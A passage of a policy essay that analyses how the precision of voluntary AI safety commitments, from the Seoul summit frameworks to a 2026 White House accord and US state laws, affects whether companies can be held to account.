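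Their theoretical argument is more useful. A government may ratify a precise treaty because it also binds neighbouring countries, and vague wording removes that advantage. In their model, precision attracts members when most countries have strong institutions but deters them when countries' capacities are spread evenly from weak to strong. By the same logic, an AI company that already publishes its test results has a reason to sign an exact promise that would make its rivals publish theirs too. This may partly explain why so many companies signed the EU's code of practice.

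### Four costs and the evidence for each

Loose wording can do four different kinds of damage after a forum closes. The grades below are the author's.

| Cost | Evidence from other fields | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can hold the signatories to account | Strong | Strong |
| Signatories shift effort to whatever the text specifies | Moderate | None yet |
| Somebody else decides later what the text means | Clear cases, frequency unknown | Clear cases, frequency unknown |
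| The public believes that the forum settled something | Very weak | Very weak |

Vague promises reduce accountability almost by definition, so the White House study mainly indicates how large the problem is. Two researchers who had reviewed hundreds of documents still disagreed on a quarter of the marks, so a journalist with only an afternoon would have little chance of showing that a company had broken its promise.

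Linos and Pegram have good evidence that governments neglected optional provisions, but only tentative evidence that some shifted effort away from them and did less than before. Writing for Good Authority in 2016, they warned that the same could happen under the Paris climate agreement, which is firm about cutting emissions and loose about adapting to a warmer climate. The idea could be tested on AI using the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to assess four named risks but lets them decide whether to assess discrimination. If effort shifts as Linos and Pegram suspect, companies will report fewer tests for discrimination after July 2025 than before, and anyone could count those tests in the documents that companies publish with new models. A fall would not be conclusive, since American politics also turned against such tests at about that time.

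When a decision depends on a loosely worded text, somebody has to interpret it. This need not be a problem if the text gives the job to someone suitable, as the EU's AI Act did when it left its vaguer duties to be spelled out in a code. But in Chile the interpreter was a minister defending the government's own bill, and for the White House commitments it was often the company that had made the promise. Wang and colleagues offered an independent reading of the commitments, but no company has to accept it. These cases show that the people a text is meant to bind can end up defining it, though nobody has counted how often this happens.

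False reassurance is the least certain harm. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the "illusion" of significant action. This is plausible, but they did not ask the public. The Scottish case suggests that most people may never notice. One interviewee told Einhauser that the assembly "means nothing to anyone".

Researchers could test this with an inexpensive survey. They would show half of a random sample a news report that leading AI companies had agreed on "more transparent governance", and the other half an unrelated report. They would then ask everyone whether AI companies have to publish their safety tests, and whether the country needs a law requiring it. If the first group were more likely to think companies already had to publish, or less likely to want a law, the vague statement would have done harm even though nobody had broken it. A third group could read the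 version that specifies 15 or 30 days, because a precise voluntary promise might reassure people even more.

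## Deadlines, named duties and public checking

When Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 White House commitments, they had to choose their own cut-off date because most of the promises had no deadline. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a text that did have one. Each agreed to publish, before the next summit, a safety framework explaining how it would detect and limit the worst dangers from its models. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Four more companies joined later.

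### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British government hosts the official text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The introduction contains the deadline, and eight clauses follow. The table shows where each of these nine promises falls on the specificity scale.

| What each company promised | Date | What stays open | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks | By the summit in France | Which risks are "severe" | 2 |
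| Assess risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | None | Whether to test during training at all | 1 |
| Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" | With the framework | Where the thresholds lie | 1 |
| Explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds | With the framework | How strong the measures must be | 1 |
| Not develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below them | None | Who judges whether it can | 1 |
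| Keep investing in its ability to do all this | None | How much | 0 |
| Assign roles and sufficient resources | None | How much is sufficient | 0 |
| Report publicly on how it is carrying this out, unless that adds risk or reveals too much commercial information | None | How much is too much | 1 |
| Explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | With the framework | Whether outsiders need to take part | 1 |

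The promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is the most demanding, but each company sets its own threshold, measures how close its model has come to it, and decides whether its precautions are good enough. Tech Monitor reported in 2024 that the signatories had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds, though they had promised to take advice from governments or independent watchdogs.

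The introduction also lets companies change their approach as the science develops if they publicly explain the change, a provision that became important two years later.

### Who met the deadline

The next summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Nobody at Seoul had been given the job of checking, so outside groups did it unasked. METR, the organisation that tests AI agents, keeps a public list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the organisation also checked each framework for nine elements, including thresholds, protection of model weights and conditions for stopping work on a model. METR does not rank the companies, but its entries add up as follows:

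| Elements present, out of nine | Companies |
|---|---|
| 9 | Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 8 | Amazon |
| 7 | Magic |
| 6 | xAI |
| 5 | Naver, Nvidia |
| 4 | Cohere |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At most eleven companies had a finished framework when the Paris summit opened, because xAI had published only a draft. The company promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August 2025.

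The deadline seems to have had an effect. Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon all published in the first ten days of February, and it is hard to think of another reason for the rush. The summit can't explain all twelve frameworks, though, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs when the companies signed in Seoul.

Anyone can see that Mistral AI or Zhipu is missing from the list, but the count depends a little on the undefined word "severe". METR observes that Cohere and Nvidia concentrate on risks in particular fields instead of catastrophes, so a strict reader might count ten frameworks. A generous reader might accept IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI on its devices, and count fourteen. Six companies have published nothing that even a generous reader would count. Their promise to publish applied even if they had not yet built a frontier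 model, which the Seoul text defines as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models.

The quality of a framework is much harder to judge than whether one exists. METR records whether an element is present and notes that listing a document does not endorse its substance. In late 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company could dispute its score by objecting to the criteria, because the signatories had never agreed on any, but it could not object in the same way to being listed as having no framework.

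### Four thresholds for the same weapon

The frameworks show what happens when each company defines "intolerable" for itself. Several cover AI that helps people to make biological weapons, but they draw the line in different places. These are the versions METR compared in December 2025:

| Company | The model reaches the threshold if it | The words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain weapons and use them | "Significantly" |
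| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources in a way that adds to the expected harm "at severe scale" | "Severe" |
| G42 | Enables someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a weapon | "Introductory" |

Suppose a model helps a biology graduate make a known toxin that could kill a few people. The model probably reaches the threshold in OpenAI's framework if its help goes well beyond what she could have found in 2021. It may not reach Google DeepMind's threshold, because the potential death toll is small, or G42's, because she has more than introductory experience. It reaches Anthropic's only if it also helps her use the toxin. All four companies could follow their own frameworks exactly and still treat the same model differently.

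Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds in its framework because they give "important flexibility" while the science of assessing these risks is young. That is reasonable, but it isn't a reason for thresholds to differ between companies. xAI relies more on numbers, but its thresholds are optional, since its framework describes them as ones the company "may utilize".

Some gaps are easy to check. The Seoul text covers both developing and deploying a model, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve frameworks and for halting deployment in nine. Amazon, Magic, Naver, Nvidia and xAI each lack one of the two, and Cohere lacks both. Outsiders could find these gaps only because the companies had to publish their frameworks by a set date.

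### The pause that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. It contained conditions under which the company would stop developing or deploying a model, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for replacing its old promises. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors pressed ahead. The company also argued that tests could not show clearly enough whether a model had crossed a threshold. It promised instead to publish regular reports on its models' risks and a roadmap of its safety goals.

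One serious reason for Anthropic not to pause alone is that the world might end up with equally dangerous models from companies that took less care. But competitors are most likely to press ahead when a model is valuable and dangerous, which is when a promise to pause would matter. A company that will pause only if others do should write that condition into its promise. For example, it could promise to stop training any model above a given threshold if at least three named competitors sign the same promise. Outsiders could check whether the condition had been met, and the competitors would have a reason to sign.

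The second reason suggests that the promise was harder to test than it looked. It had a trigger, but the company's own staff had to decide whether a model had reached it, using methods they did not fully trust.

The change did not clearly break the Seoul commitments. Companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, but they may revise their approach if they give reasons, which Anthropic did. As with the French climate measures, specific wording let outsiders see which promise Anthropic had dropped, though it did not prevent the retreat.

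### The White House accord before it had dates

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, agreed to four voluntary steps. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

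The government then set up the Super Intelligence Force to follow up on the accord, which few AI forums have done. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In October, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the force had told the companies to report incidents. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that the force and the six signatories agreed on when they met on 3 December.

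| Subject | September wording | Score | December wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Implement "robust internal controls" | 0 | Have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | 2 |
| Plan for the controls | None | – | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026 | 2 |
| Safety staff | Give the people who oversee models enough power | 1 | Form an internal team by 31 December 2026 | 2 |
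| Outside audit | Work with an "independent external auditor" | 1 | Hire one by 31 December 2026 | 2 |
| Board | Set up a committee to evaluate the auditors' reports | 2 | "Aim" to have an independent committee meet by 31 January 2027 | 2 |

The dates raised three of the four original subjects to a 2. The board committee already scored 2 because the accord described the body and its job. The December version adds a date but uses a weaker verb. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reported that the companies "will aim" to meet all the commitments. The White House statement applies the phrase only to the board meeting, as quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The difference matters because Linos and Pegram found that governments tended to neglect optional provisions.

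None of the five commitments scores a 3. They specify who must act, what they must do and by when, but they set no standard for the auditor's independence or access and no date for finishing an audit. Faisal adds that nobody has defined the "critical areas" that the controls are meant to monitor. On 1 January 2027 a journalist can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor, and a company that has signed a small contract for a review of a few documents can truthfully answer yes. None of the commitments requires it to name the auditor.

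Two more sentences would close most of these gaps:

> By 31 December 2026, each company will publish the name of its external auditor and a list of the models the auditor may examine. By 30 June 2027, the auditor will publish a summary of its findings, including any access request the company refused.

#### What supporters and critics made of it

Londoño, of the libertarian Cato Institute, wrote in October that the accord was in many ways a positive step, though it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* treats it as a path towards self-regulation. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord was an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta presented it as "a start" and not the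 only thing the companies would ever do. The December dates came within ten weeks, which gives his claim some support.

In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that the companies remained free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The companies have since agreed to dates, but his objection still applies because each company will write its own minimum standards by 31 January and could write down what it already does. Rugaber and colleagues noted in September that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps.

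Alex Pascal, of the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard, objected for a different reason, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the harm. On that view, even a perfectly testable voluntary text would not be enough, because a company could still break it without penalty. Trump himself told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models, yet the accord asks an auditor to do that.

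### Four ways to make a text firmer

A dated pledge is the easiest remedy to adopt. In Seoul, setting the deadline took a single phrase, and it worked best on the one action that anybody could check on a web page. The forum has to choose an action that leaves public evidence and appoint a checker before it closes. METR happened to volunteer as the checker in Seoul.

A forum can also let a smaller group go further than the rest. The six White House signatories are all among the twenty from Seoul, and each had published a framework by December 2025. None of the eight companies without a full framework signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon. A group can agree on firm terms more easily when the companies that would struggle to meet them are absent, so the accord adds duties for the companies that had already done the most. To allow this, a forum needs a rule that lets some participants sign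 without waiting for everyone, and a way for others to join later, as four companies did after Seoul.

A third possibility is a public report on a fixed schedule. A report can deal with quality as well as dates, because its writers can explain why one threshold is clearer than another. METR's comparison does some of this, but METR decides when to update it. Anthropic's risk reports are regular, but the company writes them about itself. If the forum wants an independent report, it must name the writer, set the publication date and find the money while its participants are still together. It should also ask the signatories to agree on what information they will provide. Participants at the Seoul summit could easily have added a line such as "the host will publish a table of frameworks on the first day of the next summit".

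#### When a promise becomes law

California, New York and Illinois have turned parts of these promises into duties. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the California and New York laws. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) covers New York's revenue limit and fines, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois audit rule.

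| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

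California's SB 53 goes further than the Seoul commitments by requiring a company to comply with the framework it publishes. A company can still rewrite its framework, even to withdraw a promise, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, changed its policy about seven weeks after the law took effect.

The law doesn't define "intolerable". It requires each developer to describe the thresholds it uses, so the four companies above could keep their four different thresholds for biological weapons. The New York law also covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it probably misses several of the six companies that ignored the Seoul deadline.

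Under the White House accord, six companies have promised to have an auditor by the end of 2026, but only the Illinois law requires large developers to undergo an audit every year. Federal politics could still interfere with the state laws, though Zhang and colleagues think that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress, despite a December 2025 executive order directed against them. The accord leaves room for a federal law, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps".

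A forum cannot pass a law, but it can give legislators working examples. By the time California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, legislators could read a dozen existing safety frameworks, see what companies were able to write down and require the rest to write them too. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also make frameworks compulsory. The first frameworks came before the Seoul summit, but its deadline produced many of the later ones.

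The same could happen with audits. If the six companies publish their auditors' terms and findings in 2027, officials in Illinois will have examples before the first compulsory audits in 2028. Otherwise, the officials will have to work out for themselves what an auditor needs to see.
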